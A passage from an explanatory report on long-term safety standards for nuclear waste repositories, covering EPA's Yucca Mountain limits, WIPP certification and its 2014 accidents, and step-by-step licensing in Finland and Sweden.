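EPA derived the proposed 350 millirem from the difference in natural radiation between Colorado and Amargosa Valley, the farming community south of the mountain. It reasoned that even with the repository's contribution, people there would receive no more radiation than Coloradans already did. Most commenters on the figure opposed it, saying that it was unfair to future generations and that natural radiation was no guide to what an engineered facility should be allowed to add. The comparison also became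 harder to make as EPA looked into it. Most natural exposure comes from indoor radon, experts disagreed about how to convert radon levels into doses, and about 90% of Amargosa Valley's residents lived in mobile homes.

EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) therefore replaced 350 millirem with 100, the limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for the public. That limit is meant to cover all artificial sources except medical ones, and regulators usually allow a single facility only part of it. EPA allowed Yucca Mountain the whole amount because the area had no other significant source, which may not remain true for a million years.

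A dose of 15 millirem a year carries a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 9 in a million by EPA's conversion factor, and 100 millirem a year carries a risk of about 58 in a million. The NRC's goal for people living near a reactor is 2 in a million. The gap is smaller in practice, because the reactor goal applies to an average person within ten miles, while the repository limit applies to someone chosen to be among the most exposed.

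EPA's main reason for a looser limit after 10,000 years was the growing uncertainty in predicted doses. The agency built a simplified model of the site, adjusted it to give an average dose of exactly 15 millirem at 10,000 years, and ran it until the dose peaked. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the calculated doses grew about a hundredfold. The agency argued that with results this scattered, a model could not reliably distinguish one dose from another at the 15-millirem level.

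This wide scatter shows that the calculation is imprecise, not that the limit should be higher. A regulator could equally respond by asking for a larger margin. Robert Fri, who had chaired the academy's committee, offered the Senate a better argument in 2006, speaking for himself. He said that EPA had chosen to protect a more exposed person than the committee had in mind, so applying 15 millirem to that person for a million years risked excessive caution. EPA could also say that the NRC today lets a licensed operation expose a member of the public to at most 100 millirem, although some types of facility have to meet lower limits.

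### Mean or median

A performance assessment produces hundreds of possible doses, and a repository can pass or fail depending on whether the limit applies to their mean or their median. Suppose ten equally likely runs of a model give yearly doses of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 50, 150 and 900 millirem. The mean is about 115, and the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 10. The repository would fail a 100-millirem limit on the mean but pass even a 15-millirem limit on the median. If the worst run gave 1,800 millirem instead of 900, the mean would rise to about 205 and the median would stay at 10.

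EPA had preferred the median because a few extreme runs can dominate the mean, and those runs may result from combining several pessimistic assumptions. Critics answered that the median can hide a real danger. If 40% of runs gave a dose of 1,000 millirem a year and the other 60% gave almost nothing, the median would still be close to zero. They also pointed out that the academy had recommended the mean, and EPA agreed to use it.

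The critics had the better case. If the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, as EPA's conversion factor assumes, a person's overall risk depends on the mean dose, and the median is a poor guide to it. However, the mean depends most on the extreme values, which are the hardest to estimate.

Switching from the median to the mean could matter more than lowering the limit from 350 to 100. For doses with a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(*s*²/2), where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the dose. The 95th percentile is exp(3.29*s*) times the 5th.

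| Ratio of 95th percentile to 5th | *s* | Mean ÷ median | Highest median that keeps the mean within 100 millirem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 38 millirem |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 50 | 2 millirem |

With the wider spread, a repository with a median dose of 3 millirem would have been below the 2005 limit by a factor of more than 100, but its mean dose would have exceeded the 2008 limit. Using the mean therefore makes the test harder to pass when an applicant's dose estimates are more uncertain, which partly answers the complaint that EPA had treated uncertainty as an excuse for leniency.

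### Reasonable expectation

The department has to show a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet the limits. eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, the government's online text of the rule, defines this as the NRC being satisfied, on the full record before it, that the repository will comply. It lists four characteristics of the standard:

- It requires less than absolute proof, because absolute proof is impossible when long-term performance is uncertain.
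- It accounts for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections.
- It does not exclude important parameters just because they are hard to quantify precisely.
- It focuses the analysis on the full range of defensible and reasonable values, and not only on extreme ones.

EPA introduced the phrase "reasonable expectation" in 1985, after its scientific advisers and members of the public doubted that anyone could demonstrate compliance over such long periods. It chose the phrase over "reasonable assurance", the term used in reactor licensing. A reactor runs for decades under inspection, and its owner can repair what goes wrong, but nobody will be able to compare a repository's forecast with the outcome or be relied on to repair the repository. EPA also warned that the usual way of handling ignorance, assuming the worst value for everything, may not produce the intended upper bound if analysts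 do not understand the uncertainties.

Critics said that the new phrase, "reasonable expectation," would allow weaker science. EPA had encouraged this reading by calling the standard "less stringent" than reasonable assurance in its proposed rule. In 2001 EPA explained that the standard was less stringent only in the sense that nobody can confirm a projection over thousands of years by observation. The agency denied that the standard allowed less rigorous work, and said that expert opinion should not replace field or laboratory studies merely to save money or time.

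The critics were right that the department can obtain a licence with less certainty than a reactor owner could be asked to show. That follows from the subject and would be true whatever phrase was used. They were wrong that the definition permits careless analysis, because the third characteristic forbids leaving out whatever is hard to measure. Neither phrase has a number attached, so nobody can say how much weaker the standard is. The fourth characteristic could make a practical difference, because a calculation that uses the full range of values will usually give a lower dose than one that uses only the worst values. The NRC adopted reasonable expectation for the period after closure and kept reasonable assurance for the years when workers would be handling the waste.

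### What the rules fix by decree

The academy's committee found no scientific basis for predicting how people would live in the far future or whether they would drill into the mountain. A forecast needs assumptions about both, so EPA wrote them into the rule.

| Unknown | What the department must or may assume |
|---|---|
| Future people | Society, human biology and technology stay as they were when the department applied. The person protected lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area, eats and lives like today's residents of Amargosa Valley, and drinks two litres of well water a day |
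| Climate | After 10,000 years, conditions may be constant, with values that the NRC sets by regulation |
| Human intrusion | Someone exploring for water drills one borehole through a decayed waste container into the aquifer, using present methods, at the earliest time when the drillers would not notice the container |
| Very unlikely events | The analysis leaves out anything with less than one chance in 100 million a year |
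| End of the period | The geology counts as stable until exactly one million years after closure |

Assuming that society stays as it is today avoids arguments about whether future people will have cured cancer or forgotten how to detect radiation. It also means that the calculated dose is what a present-day resident of Amargosa Valley would receive if moved into the far future. The calculation does not predict how many people will live there.

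In the drilling scenario, the dose limit applies only to contamination that travels down the borehole and reaches people through groundwater. It does not cover the drillers, who might bring waste straight to the surface. EPA excluded them because their exposure would be much the same at any repository and so would not help in judging this one. That is a fair reason to leave the drillers out of a comparison of designs, but they would still be harmed.

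For rare events, EPA kept its earlier cut-off of one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years and restated it as a yearly probability of one in 100 million. The department may ignore anything less likely, even though an event just below the cut-off has about a 1% chance of happening over a million years. The cut-off matters most for volcanoes. Published estimates of the yearly chance that one would break through the repository ranged from one in a million to about one in two billion. The department's experts put it at about 1.7 in 100 million, just high enough that the department could not ignore it.

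The department may also leave out a process that makes no significant difference in the first 10,000 years, even if it could matter later. Some commenters objected that this could hide slow damage. In response, EPA named the processes it thought most important over the longer period, including general corrosion, earthquakes and volcanic activity, and required the department to model them.

The final date is partly a convention as well. The academy had said only "on the order of" a million years, and EPA admitted that the true period of stability is unknowable. The nearest significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year, which adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million. EPA wanted a firm date so that the licensing hearing would not turn into an argument about when the period ended.

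### From rain to dose

The department applied for permission to build in June 2008. Its performance assessment follows water through the mountain to a person:

1. Rain and melted snow soak into the ground. For the time after 10,000 years, the NRC told the department to assume that between 10 and 100 millimetres of water a year would reach the depth of the repository, far more than in the project's early estimates.
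2. Some of this water drips into the tunnels, but most flows around them through the rock.
3. Titanium drip shields keep the water off about 11,000 waste packages, each with an outer layer of a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy called Alloy 22. The model estimates how fast the metals corrode and how much damage earthquakes, falling rock or magma would do.
4. Once a package fails, water dissolves some of the waste.
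5. The contaminated water seeps down about 300 metres to the water table and then moves through the aquifer to a point about 18 kilometres south.
6. The person defined in the rule pumps it up, drinks it and eats food grown with it.

The department drew 300 sets of values for the quantities it was unsure of, such as corrosion rates. For each set, it averaged the dose over possible earthquakes and eruptions to account for aleatory uncertainty. It then averaged the 300 results to account for epistemic uncertainty.

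| Test | Limit on the mean yearly dose | Highest mean the department calculated |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 millirem | 0.24 millirem |
| 10,000 to one million years | 100 millirem | About 2 millirem |
| Drilling, which the department expected no earlier than 200,000 years after closure | 100 millirem | About 0.01 millirem |

The department's highest median dose after 10,000 years was about 1 millirem, far below either limit. By its figures, neither the long dispute over mean and median nor the change in the limit from 350 to 100 millirem would have affected the outcome.

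The figure of 2 millirem is an average weighted by probability, not a dose the department expected anyone to receive. Most of it came from earthquakes and from magma entering the tunnels. The model assumed that such magma would destroy the protection of every package. The resulting dose would be far above the average, but it was weighted by the small probability of this happening.

A more serious concern is that the department's estimate of the peak dose fell from around 150 millirem in 2002 to 2 millirem six years later, after it changed its models and parts of the design. Better knowledge may justify the lower figure, but a 75-fold change in six years makes the 50-fold margin below the limit less reassuring.

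EPA called the failure of the waste packages the main influence on the size and timing of the peak dose and the "overriding uncertainty" in the assessment. The department estimated the corrosion rate of Alloy 22, the packages' metal, largely from samples it had kept in test solutions for about five years, and extrapolated over periods up to 200,000 times as long. The assessment also assumed that the drip shields would be installed, which the department planned to do shortly before closing the repository, roughly a century after opening it. Nevada argued that a later government might never pay for them.

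### The Technical Review Board

When Congress chose Yucca Mountain in 1987, it also created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board to examine the Department of Energy's science. The president appoints its eleven part-time members from a list that the National Academy of Sciences draws up. The board can demand documents and must report to Congress, but it cannot stop a project.

In January 2002, shortly before the government recommended the site, the board told Congress that the technical basis for the department's performance estimates was "weak to moderate". It added that it knew of no single factor that would rule the site out. Congress approved the site that July, over Nevada's objection. The board's judgment had no formal effect, but it gave Congress and the public an assessment from people with no stake in the result.

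The board's best-known technical dispute with the department was about heat. Under the department's design, decaying waste would keep the tunnels above the boiling point of water for centuries. In 2003 the board warned that salts in the tunnel dust could then draw moisture from the air and form a brine that would corrode through the packages. The department presented new evidence at a workshop in May 2004, and two months later the board said that the brines it had worried about were unlikely to form in significant amounts. The board had identified a specific way for the packages to fail, and the department had to answer with data. That is a stronger check than asking reviewers whether they find a model generally reasonable, though it covers only the failures they think of.

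### The staff review and the missing licence

The Obama administration decided to abandon the project, and in 2010 the department asked to withdraw its application. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the department had cited no technical or safety problem, according to OKDiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*. An NRC licensing board refused the request, but Congress had stopped providing money and the NRC suspended the proceeding in 2011. Two years later, a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume the proceeding with the roughly $11 million it had left.

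The NRC staff used the money to finish their review. In October 2014 they found a reasonable expectation that the repository would meet the limits for the period after closure. In January 2015 they published the last two volumes and recommended against authorising construction, for reasons unrelated to the million-year forecast: the department did not control all the land or hold the water rights it needed, and the environmental review lacked a supplement on groundwater, which the staff completed in 2016.

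The staff's conclusion is the only official finding that a repository would meet the million-year standard, but it is far from a licence. The law requires a hearing before judges, and Nevada and others had raised about 300 objections to be heard there, many of them to the performance assessment. The hearing never took place, so nobody has cross-examined the department's experts on corrosion or volcanoes. The plan to keep testing the assumptions after licensing, known as performance confirmation, was never used either.

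In late 2026, federal law still designates Yucca Mountain, the license application is still pending and the licensing proceeding is still suspended (Homeland Security News Wire, *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*). More than 95,000 metric tons of waste have built up around the country (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). In July the department named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", whose work could include final disposal (Pahrump Valley Times' *'Yucca Mountain is dead'* lists the preliminary agreements). The department expects that Congress would have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted site. A bill from Nevada's senators would go further, repealing the designation and revoking the licensing proceeding (Pahrump Valley Times, *Nevada senators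 want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository 'remains dead'*).

The million-year standard applies only to Yucca Mountain, and EPA said in 2008 that nobody should treat it as a precedent. Unless the rules change, a repository in any of the five states would come under the general rule, which has a 10,000-year compliance period.

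## The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant: certification with repeated renewal

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in southeastern New Mexico is the only working deep repository for long-lived nuclear waste in the United States. The Department of Energy has been burying waste from the weapons programme there since March 1999, about 655 metres down in an ancient salt bed. Most of it is clothing, tools, rags and sludge contaminated with small amounts of plutonium and similar elements. The law excludes spent fuel from commercial reactors. Salt creeps under pressure, so the tunnels should eventually close around the drums and seal them in.

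EPA judges the plant's long-term safety under its general repository rule, which covers 10,000 years and from which Congress exempted Yucca Mountain. The Department of Energy has to apply to renew the plant's approval every five years until the plant closes.

### Limits tied to probabilities

Yucca Mountain's limits apply to the dose one person receives. WIPP also has a dose limit, but its main limit is on the total radioactivity that escapes over 10,000 years. EPA sets a release limit for each radioactive element. According to CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 191*, an online copy of EPA's table, the limit for plutonium is 100 curies per unit of waste. For WIPP's kind of waste, a unit contains one million curies of long-lived alpha emitters, so the plutonium limit is one ten-thousandth of that amount.

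Several elements may escape together. Analysts divide each release *Q* by its limit *L* and add up the fractions:

*R* = *Q*₁/*L*₁ + *Q*₂/*L*₂ + …

A repository holding three units of waste has a release limit of 300 curies for plutonium and 300 for americium. If 60 curies of plutonium and 30 of americium escape, *R* is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 "EPA units".

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* limits the chance that the release *R* exceeds 1 to less than one in 10, and the chance that it exceeds 10 to less than one in 1,000. The standard of proof is "reasonable expectation", as at Yucca Mountain.

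The department expects no release if nobody drills into the repository. But the region produces oil and gas, and a future driller may not know the waste is there. A drill could bring up pieces of waste, or gas pressure could blow solids up the hole. Brine containing dissolved plutonium could rise to the surface, or leak into a water-bearing layer called the Culebra and flow past the site boundary. The National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) explains that the department must also consider nearby potash mining and the injection of fluid into oil wells.

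### A worked curve

An exceedance curve shows, for each size of release, the probability that the actual release will be larger. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only one kind of event matters: a drill passes through the waste into pressurised brine, and each such event releases 6 EPA units. If the events are independent and *m* is the number expected in 10,000 years, the chance of none is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of exactly one is *m*e⁻ᵐ. Exceeding 1 unit takes at least one event, and exceeding 10 takes at least two:

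P(*R* > 1) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ

P(*R* > 10) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*)

Nobody knows *m*, so suppose that analysts consider two values equally likely.

| | Chance of exceeding 1 unit | Chance of exceeding 10 units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10% | 0.1% | |
| Curve A, *m* = 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.005% | Passes |
| Curve B, *m* = 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.12% | Fails |
| Mean of the two curves | 2.9% | 0.06% | Passes |

Each curve describes aleatory uncertainty, and the gap between them reflects epistemic uncertainty. EPA applies the limits to the mean curve, so this repository passes even though there is an even chance that curve B, which fails, is the correct one. It would fail only if analysts gave curve B a weight of more than about 82%. The result therefore depends on how they weigh the possible values of *m*, which is a matter of judgment when data are scarce.

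A real assessment has dozens of uncertain quantities. The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Results of performance assessments* requires the department to calculate enough curves that, at releases of 1 and 10 units, the highest has at least a 95% chance of lying above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. With *n* independent curves, that chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at *n* = 299. This is the rule of three again. The department calculates 300 curves.

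The department must also show with 95% statistical confidence that the mean curve meets the limits. Unlike reasonable assurance, this requirement is numerical, but it covers only the error that comes from calculating a limited number of curves, which the department can reduce by calculating more. If all 300 curves relied on the same wrong theory of how plutonium dissolves, the confidence level would be unaffected.

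### The 1998 certification

The department applied in October 1996, and EPA certified the plant in May 1998 after hearings and public comment. EPA's rules required outside specialists to review the conceptual models behind the assessment. Their panel examined 24 models and, after more work by the department, accepted all but one. The rejected model described how gas pressure would blow solids up a borehole. The panel still accepted the quantities it produced, because separate calculations suggested that they were too high. EPA agreed, and the department replaced the model before the first renewal. Using a rejected model is defensible when other evidence shows which way it errs, but the assessment then depends on that evidence.

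EPA also had the department rerun the assessment with different values for some inputs, and the plant still passed. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998) attached four conditions to the approval.

| Subject | What EPA required in 1998 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Seals between groups of storage rooms, called panels | The strongest of four proposed designs, in concrete made with salt brine | EPA allowed mined salt and steel bulkheads instead |
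| Quality assurance | EPA's approval of each site's programme before the site ships waste | EPA audits the sites |
| Waste contents | EPA's approval of how each site measures and tracks them | At first only stored debris from Los Alamos qualified; EPA approved other sites one by one |
| Markers and records to warn future people | A firmer schedule and evidence that the plan is feasible | Not due until the last renewal before closure |

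The second and third conditions allowed the plant to open before anyone had checked most of the waste, some of which did not yet exist. EPA certified that the plant would comply if the waste stayed within stated limits, then enforced the limits site by site. EPA can modify or revoke the certification through rulemaking, or suspend it immediately if public health is threatened.

Some members of the public had asked EPA to compare the risk of burying the waste with the risk of leaving it above ground. EPA answered that Congress had asked only whether the plant met the disposal rules. This kept the decision manageable, but the acceptance criterion therefore excluded the risk of delay.

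### The accidents of February 2014

On 5 February 2014 a salt-hauling truck caught fire underground. All 86 people below got out, and six went to hospital after breathing smoke. The department's investigators called the fire preventable. They found that oily residue had built up on the truck, which was almost 30 years old, and that someone had disabled its automatic fire suppression system.

Nine days later, an underground air monitor detected radiation from a drum from Los Alamos that had burst. Most of the contaminated air went through filters, but some leaked past them to the surface, and more than 20 workers later tested positive for small amounts of internal contamination. The estimated dose to the public was well below the legal limit.

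Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with nitrate salts and added a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. The laboratory's procedure called for an organic absorbent, but its chemists had meant an inorganic one, such as clay. Nitrates can react with organic material, and the mixture heated up until the drum burst. The investigators blamed the laboratory for failing to review the change properly and criticised safety management and ventilation at WIPP.

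The plant did not reopen until January 2017. The department first estimated that recovery would cost about $242 million, not counting a new ventilation system. It also agreed to a $74 million settlement with New Mexico. In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* put the long-term cost at more than $2 billion, mostly because the plant would have to stay open longer.

| Prediction | What the accidents showed |
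|---|---|
| Releases will stay within EPA's limits for 10,000 years after closure | Almost nothing directly |
| The waste will match its documentation and be safe to store | Wrong for this drum, and others from Los Alamos contained the same mixture |
| The plant will operate without releasing radioactivity to the surface | Wrong, though the release was small |
| The department will seal the panels as designed | Wrong for four of the original ten |

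The burst drum is weak evidence against the 10,000-year forecast because the forecast does not rely on the drums to contain the waste. EPA's condition on waste contents also did not directly cover the fault, because it concerned radioactivity and the materials that affect long-term containment. New Mexico's hazardous-waste permit governed which chemicals could share a drum.

The accident has some bearing on the forecast, because the forecast takes the contents of the drums as an input and sites like Los Alamos supply that information. A laboratory that made one serious packing error could also make errors in the records that matter for containment. In 2016 Cameron Tracy, Megan Dustin and Rodney Ewing argued in *Nature* that the government should reassess the repository's safety before sending surplus weapons plutonium there.

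The contamination also kept workers from maintaining the southern end of the repository, and the roof there became unsafe. The department abandoned Panel 9 and gave up plans to seal Panels 3 to 6 individually, so it had to forecast the behaviour of a different layout from the one EPA had certified.

### Renewal every five years

For each renewal, the department must submit new site data, monitoring results, and an account of the waste added and any departures from earlier assumptions. It can summarise whatever is still valid. It also updates the performance assessment. Changes to the plant need separate approval. Unlike the original certification, a renewal is exempt from rulemaking and court review.

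EPA has never refused to recertify WIPP. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* lists four applications, from 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2019, and their approvals in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. The last two reviews each took more than three years.

EPA's unbroken record of approval could mean that the plant is safe or that EPA is lenient. The latest decision is some evidence against leniency, because EPA disagreed with much of the department's work. For example, the department had changed how it estimated the chance that a future borehole would be filled with a continuous plug, which the assessment treats as leak-proof. The new estimate was 40%, up from 4%, and was based on boreholes in a surrounding area where the rules require such plugs to protect potash. EPA pointed out that about 60% of the boreholes plugged there since 1988 had no continuous plug, presumably because regulators often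 grant waivers. The repository lies in a part of the area with no potash worth mining, so a borehole through it would probably get a waiver too.

EPA also found errors in the chemical database that made some elements, in their most soluble form, look about ten times less soluble than they should. It thought the department had underestimated how much of the plutonium would be in that form. EPA corrected both problems and reran the department's computer codes. Its *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022) uses the mean curve from these runs to give the size of release that has a stated chance of being exceeded.

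| Calculation | Release with a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded (EPA units) | Release with a 1-in-1,000 chance (EPA units) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 | 10 |
| Department's assessment | 0.069 | 0.75 |
| With the earlier method for borehole plugs | 0.079 | 0.90 |
| With corrected solubilities | 0.078 | 1.19 |
| With all of EPA's changes to the chemistry | 0.117 | 1.52 |
| With the chemistry and plug changes together | 0.167 | 1.77 |

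The corrections more than doubled the calculated releases, but they were still a little over a sixth of the limits. EPA renewed the certification and told the department not to use its 2019 assessment as a baseline without adjusting it.

One large assumption had the opposite effect. The department had no finished model of the new layout, so it assumed the empty tunnels in the south would stay open for 10,000 years and ignored most of the benefit of the remaining seals. EPA called this physically unrealistic but accepted it after its own calculations confirmed that it overstated releases. Oreskes and colleagues warned that errors can cancel each other unnoticed. EPA at least identified the errors in this case and checked whether each one raised or lowered the predicted releases.

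The review looks serious and the margin comfortable, which is a good reason for approval. The review's main weakness is that EPA used the department's codes, so a mistake in the underlying models would affect both sets of results. The 2019 application included no new peer reviews that might have found such a mistake. Justice Douglas's worry about momentum also applies. EPA has not had to decide what to do if the plant failed the test after thousands of shipments were already underground, with no other repository to take them.

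The renewal process has continued to affect research between decisions. EPA's *WIPP News* reports that in 2024 and 2025 the agency examined experiments by Los Alamos National Laboratory's Carlsbad office on the form that plutonium would take underground. It rejected some results because the experiments did not match expected conditions, and others because the records did not meet its quality standards.

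As of late 2026, the 2022 renewal is the most recent. The next application was due in March 2024, but in 2023 EPA agreed to count the five years from the date it declared the previous application complete. That moved the deadline to 26 November 2026, more than seven and a half years after the last application. The extension gave the department more time for experiments, but it also made outsiders wait longer for a corrected assessment.

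The plant is expanding. EPA approved two replacement panels in July 2025, and the Department of Energy's *EIS-0026-S2* (2026) records an August decision to excavate more. The plant narrowly avoided two accidents that August, according to federal safety board staff cited in ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

On 4 December New Mexico moved to revoke the plant's state hazardous-waste permit, which is separate from EPA's certification. The state objects that some waste has not reached the plant. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that the 2,600 drums are still at Los Alamos, where wildfires are a threat. The plant will keep operating while the state drafts a new permit. The dispute is partly about the danger of leaving waste above ground, which EPA excluded from its 1998 decision.

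### Performance confirmation

Performance confirmation means choosing measurements that could show an approved forecast to be wrong, and continuing to take them after approval. The NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain (10 CFR 63, Subpart F) require the operator to record baseline conditions before construction and waste disturb them, then compare later readings with the values assumed in the licence application. If they differ significantly, the operator must work out what the difference means for the repository, decide whether the design needs changing, and report to the NRC. The programme runs until closure and includes tests of waste packages and seals.

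WIPP has a similar programme under EPA's rules, in which the department tracks ten quantities. Four describe how the salt closes in and cracks, and two concern the water in the Culebra. The other four are the sinking of the ground surface, the radioactivity of the buried waste, the regional drilling rate, and the chance that a drill will hit pressurised brine. The department sets trigger values in advance where it can. It has to investigate any reading beyond a trigger value, though such a reading does not prove that the plant breaks the rules.

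A few decades of readings cannot directly confirm a forecast for 10,000 years. WIPP has held waste for about 27 years. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with almost no prior belief and sees no failure in that time should give the plant a 27/(27 + 10,000) chance, or about 0.3%, of lasting another 10,000 years. Nearly all the confidence in the forecast therefore has to come from geology, chemistry and models.

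Supporters reply that monitoring can still refute the forecast's early assumptions. In the 1980s, before any waste arrived at WIPP, test rooms closed about three times as fast as models based on laboratory tests had predicted, and modellers had to revise their account of the salt. Later, water levels in the Culebra rose in ways the original flow model did not account for. The department drilled new wells, investigated leaking boreholes and potash mines as possible causes, and recalibrated the model.

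Drilling shows a limit of this reply. EPA's rules require the department to assume that the average rate of deep drilling in the region over the past 100 years will continue for the next 10,000. Because of the oil boom, that average roughly doubled between the 1996 and 2019 applications. In the worked example, doubling *m* from 0.05 to 0.1 nearly quadruples the chance of exceeding 10 units. The increase is evidence that drilling over one century is a poor predictor of drilling over the next 10,000 years, but the rules fix that assumption, so new drilling data can change only the rate.

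The reply is strongest for processes already under way, such as the creep of the salt, and weaker for those that matter most after closure. EPA's largest corrections in 2022 concerned how plutonium dissolves in brine, which scientists study in the laboratory because most of the waste is not in brine now. Gas pressure will build in sealed rooms, where instruments are hard to maintain and their cables could create a path for leaks. The department can stop monitoring once it shows that no significant concerns remain, and it will probably stop long before most of these processes are complete.

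## Finland and Sweden: repositories licensed in steps

On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the waste company Posiva to operate a repository for spent reactor fuel at Olkiluoto, on the west coast. According to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), no other country has issued such a licence. Sweden plans a repository of the same design at Forsmark but has not started digging tunnels. Both countries divide the approval into several decisions before the first canister goes underground, and ask for more evidence at each. WIPP, by contrast, was fully certified before any waste arrived and has been recertified since.

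### Copper, clay and granite

Swedish engineers published the design, called KBS-3, in 1983. Each canister has a copper shell five centimetres thick around a cast-iron insert, which holds the fuel assemblies and carries the mechanical load. Machines lower the canister into a hole in the floor of a tunnel 400 to 450 metres down (somewhat deeper at Forsmark) and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. The clay slows the water that could bring corrosive substances to the copper, and would slow any radioactive material that escaped the canister. The surrounding granite isolates the waste from people and keeps the chemical conditions stable.

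Jaakko Leino of STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, says the repository's safety does not depend on any single structure or material (*Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle*, STUK, 2026). Greenpeace's nuclear specialist, Heinz Smital, disagrees. He warns that groundwater could become contaminated if the copper around the spent fuel fails, and says that countries other than Finland and Sweden rely on geological barriers (*Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager*, dpa-AFX).

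Granite has cracks that carry water, so this design depends more on its canisters than a repository in salt does. The barriers can also fail together. SKB, the Swedish waste company, found that meltwater from a future ice sheet could wash clay out of some holes, and sulphide in the groundwater would then reach the copper much faster. Even so, SKB calculated in 2011 that on average fewer than one of about 6,000 canisters would corrode through in a million years. The forecast depends on a correct account of how copper corrodes.

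### Limits that change with time

Both regulators change their test as the forecast gets longer, in different ways.

| Time after closure | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 years | At most 0.1 millisievert a year to the most exposed people | Yearly risk of harm at most one in a million, with the most detailed calculations |
| Up to about 10,000 years | The same dose limit, for at least several thousand years | The same risk limit, checked against several ways the site might develop |
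| Up to about 100,000 years | Limits on the radioactivity released each year | The same |
| Up to one million years | Release limits | Calculated risk is one indicator among several, such as the state of the barriers |

In the units used for Yucca Mountain, the Finnish dose limit is 10 millirem a year. The Swedish limit covers cancer and hereditary harm, for which the regulator assumes a risk of 7.3% per sievert. It therefore corresponds to a yearly dose of

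10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.073 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ sievert

or 1.4 millirem, about a seventieth of what Yucca Mountain may deliver after 10,000 years. The comparison is rough, because the two countries define the exposed person differently.

The Finnish release limits combine different elements in the same way as WIPP's, but they apply to yearly releases. The limit is 0.1 gigabecquerels a year for iodine-129 and 0.3 for carbon-14, averaged over up to 1,000 years. To show that it meets these limits, Posiva does not have to say what people will eat or where they will dig wells in 50,000 years. The release limits are a subsidiary goal, and STUK chose them so that the radiation would at most be comparable to that from natural sources. To do that, STUK had to make its own assumptions about how radioactivity will reach people.

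Sweden keeps its risk limit beyond about 100,000 years, roughly one ice-age cycle, but the regulator's guidance says that a strict comparison with the limit is not meaningful over such long periods. An applicant whose calculated risk exceeds the limit has to explain why and describe possible improvements. This approach is more candid than EPA's at Yucca Mountain, where the agency cited growing uncertainty as a reason for a higher limit. But unlike the Finnish rule, it gives outsiders no clear way to tell when an applicant has failed.

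### Finland's four decisions

| Decision | Evidence required | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle, 2000 | A preliminary safety appraisal that found no obstacle, and the consent of the municipality, Eurajoki | Conditions at repository depth and most of the design |
| Construction licence, 2015 | A preliminary safety report and a safety case for the site | Whether Posiva could make and install the barriers as designed |
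| Operating licence, 2026 | A final safety report, an updated safety case and an organisation ready to operate | Some details of the system as installed |
| Permission to start | STUK's inspection of the finished plant | Not yet given |

Finland's parliament ratified the decision in principle in 2001 by 159 votes to three. At that stage, STUK only had to establish that nothing indicated a safe repository was impossible. Posiva then dug down to the planned depth and studied the rock there before applying to build the repository.

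The government can grant an operating licence only if STUK's opinion is favourable. Posiva applied in December 2021, and the ministry asked for that opinion by the end of 2023. STUK delivered it on 4 August 2026, about 31 months late. Posiva had changed parts of the design during the review, and World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Finnish repository further delayed* reports that Posiva had to redo the affected documents. One change was to the clay, and STUK wrote in December 2025, in *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, that Posiva still had to demonstrate that the new material would perform.

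The licence allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva cannot start until STUK has inspected the plant, and it has given no start date. It must also submit an updated safety case within ten years. STUK asked for the update so that the safety case would match the disposal system actually put into use, which suggests that the current one does not match it in every detail. Posiva applied for a licence to the end of 2070 but expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, so a later government will have to decide again.

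Posiva also checks each disposal hole and will reject any whose shape or quality deviates from the requirements, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository*. These checks give immediate results and test an assumption behind the long-term forecast, that canisters sit in sound rock.

### The copper dispute

Engineers chose copper because textbook chemistry says that pure water without oxygen should barely attack it. The expected reaction is

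2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

It stops when the hydrogen around the metal reaches a certain pressure. At 73°C the reaction needs about 87,000 joules per mole, so the pressure at which it stops, in atmospheres, is roughly

exp(−87,000 ÷ (8.314 × 346)) ≈ 10⁻¹³

where 8.314 is the gas constant and 346 the temperature in kelvins. A canister would lose almost nothing before that.

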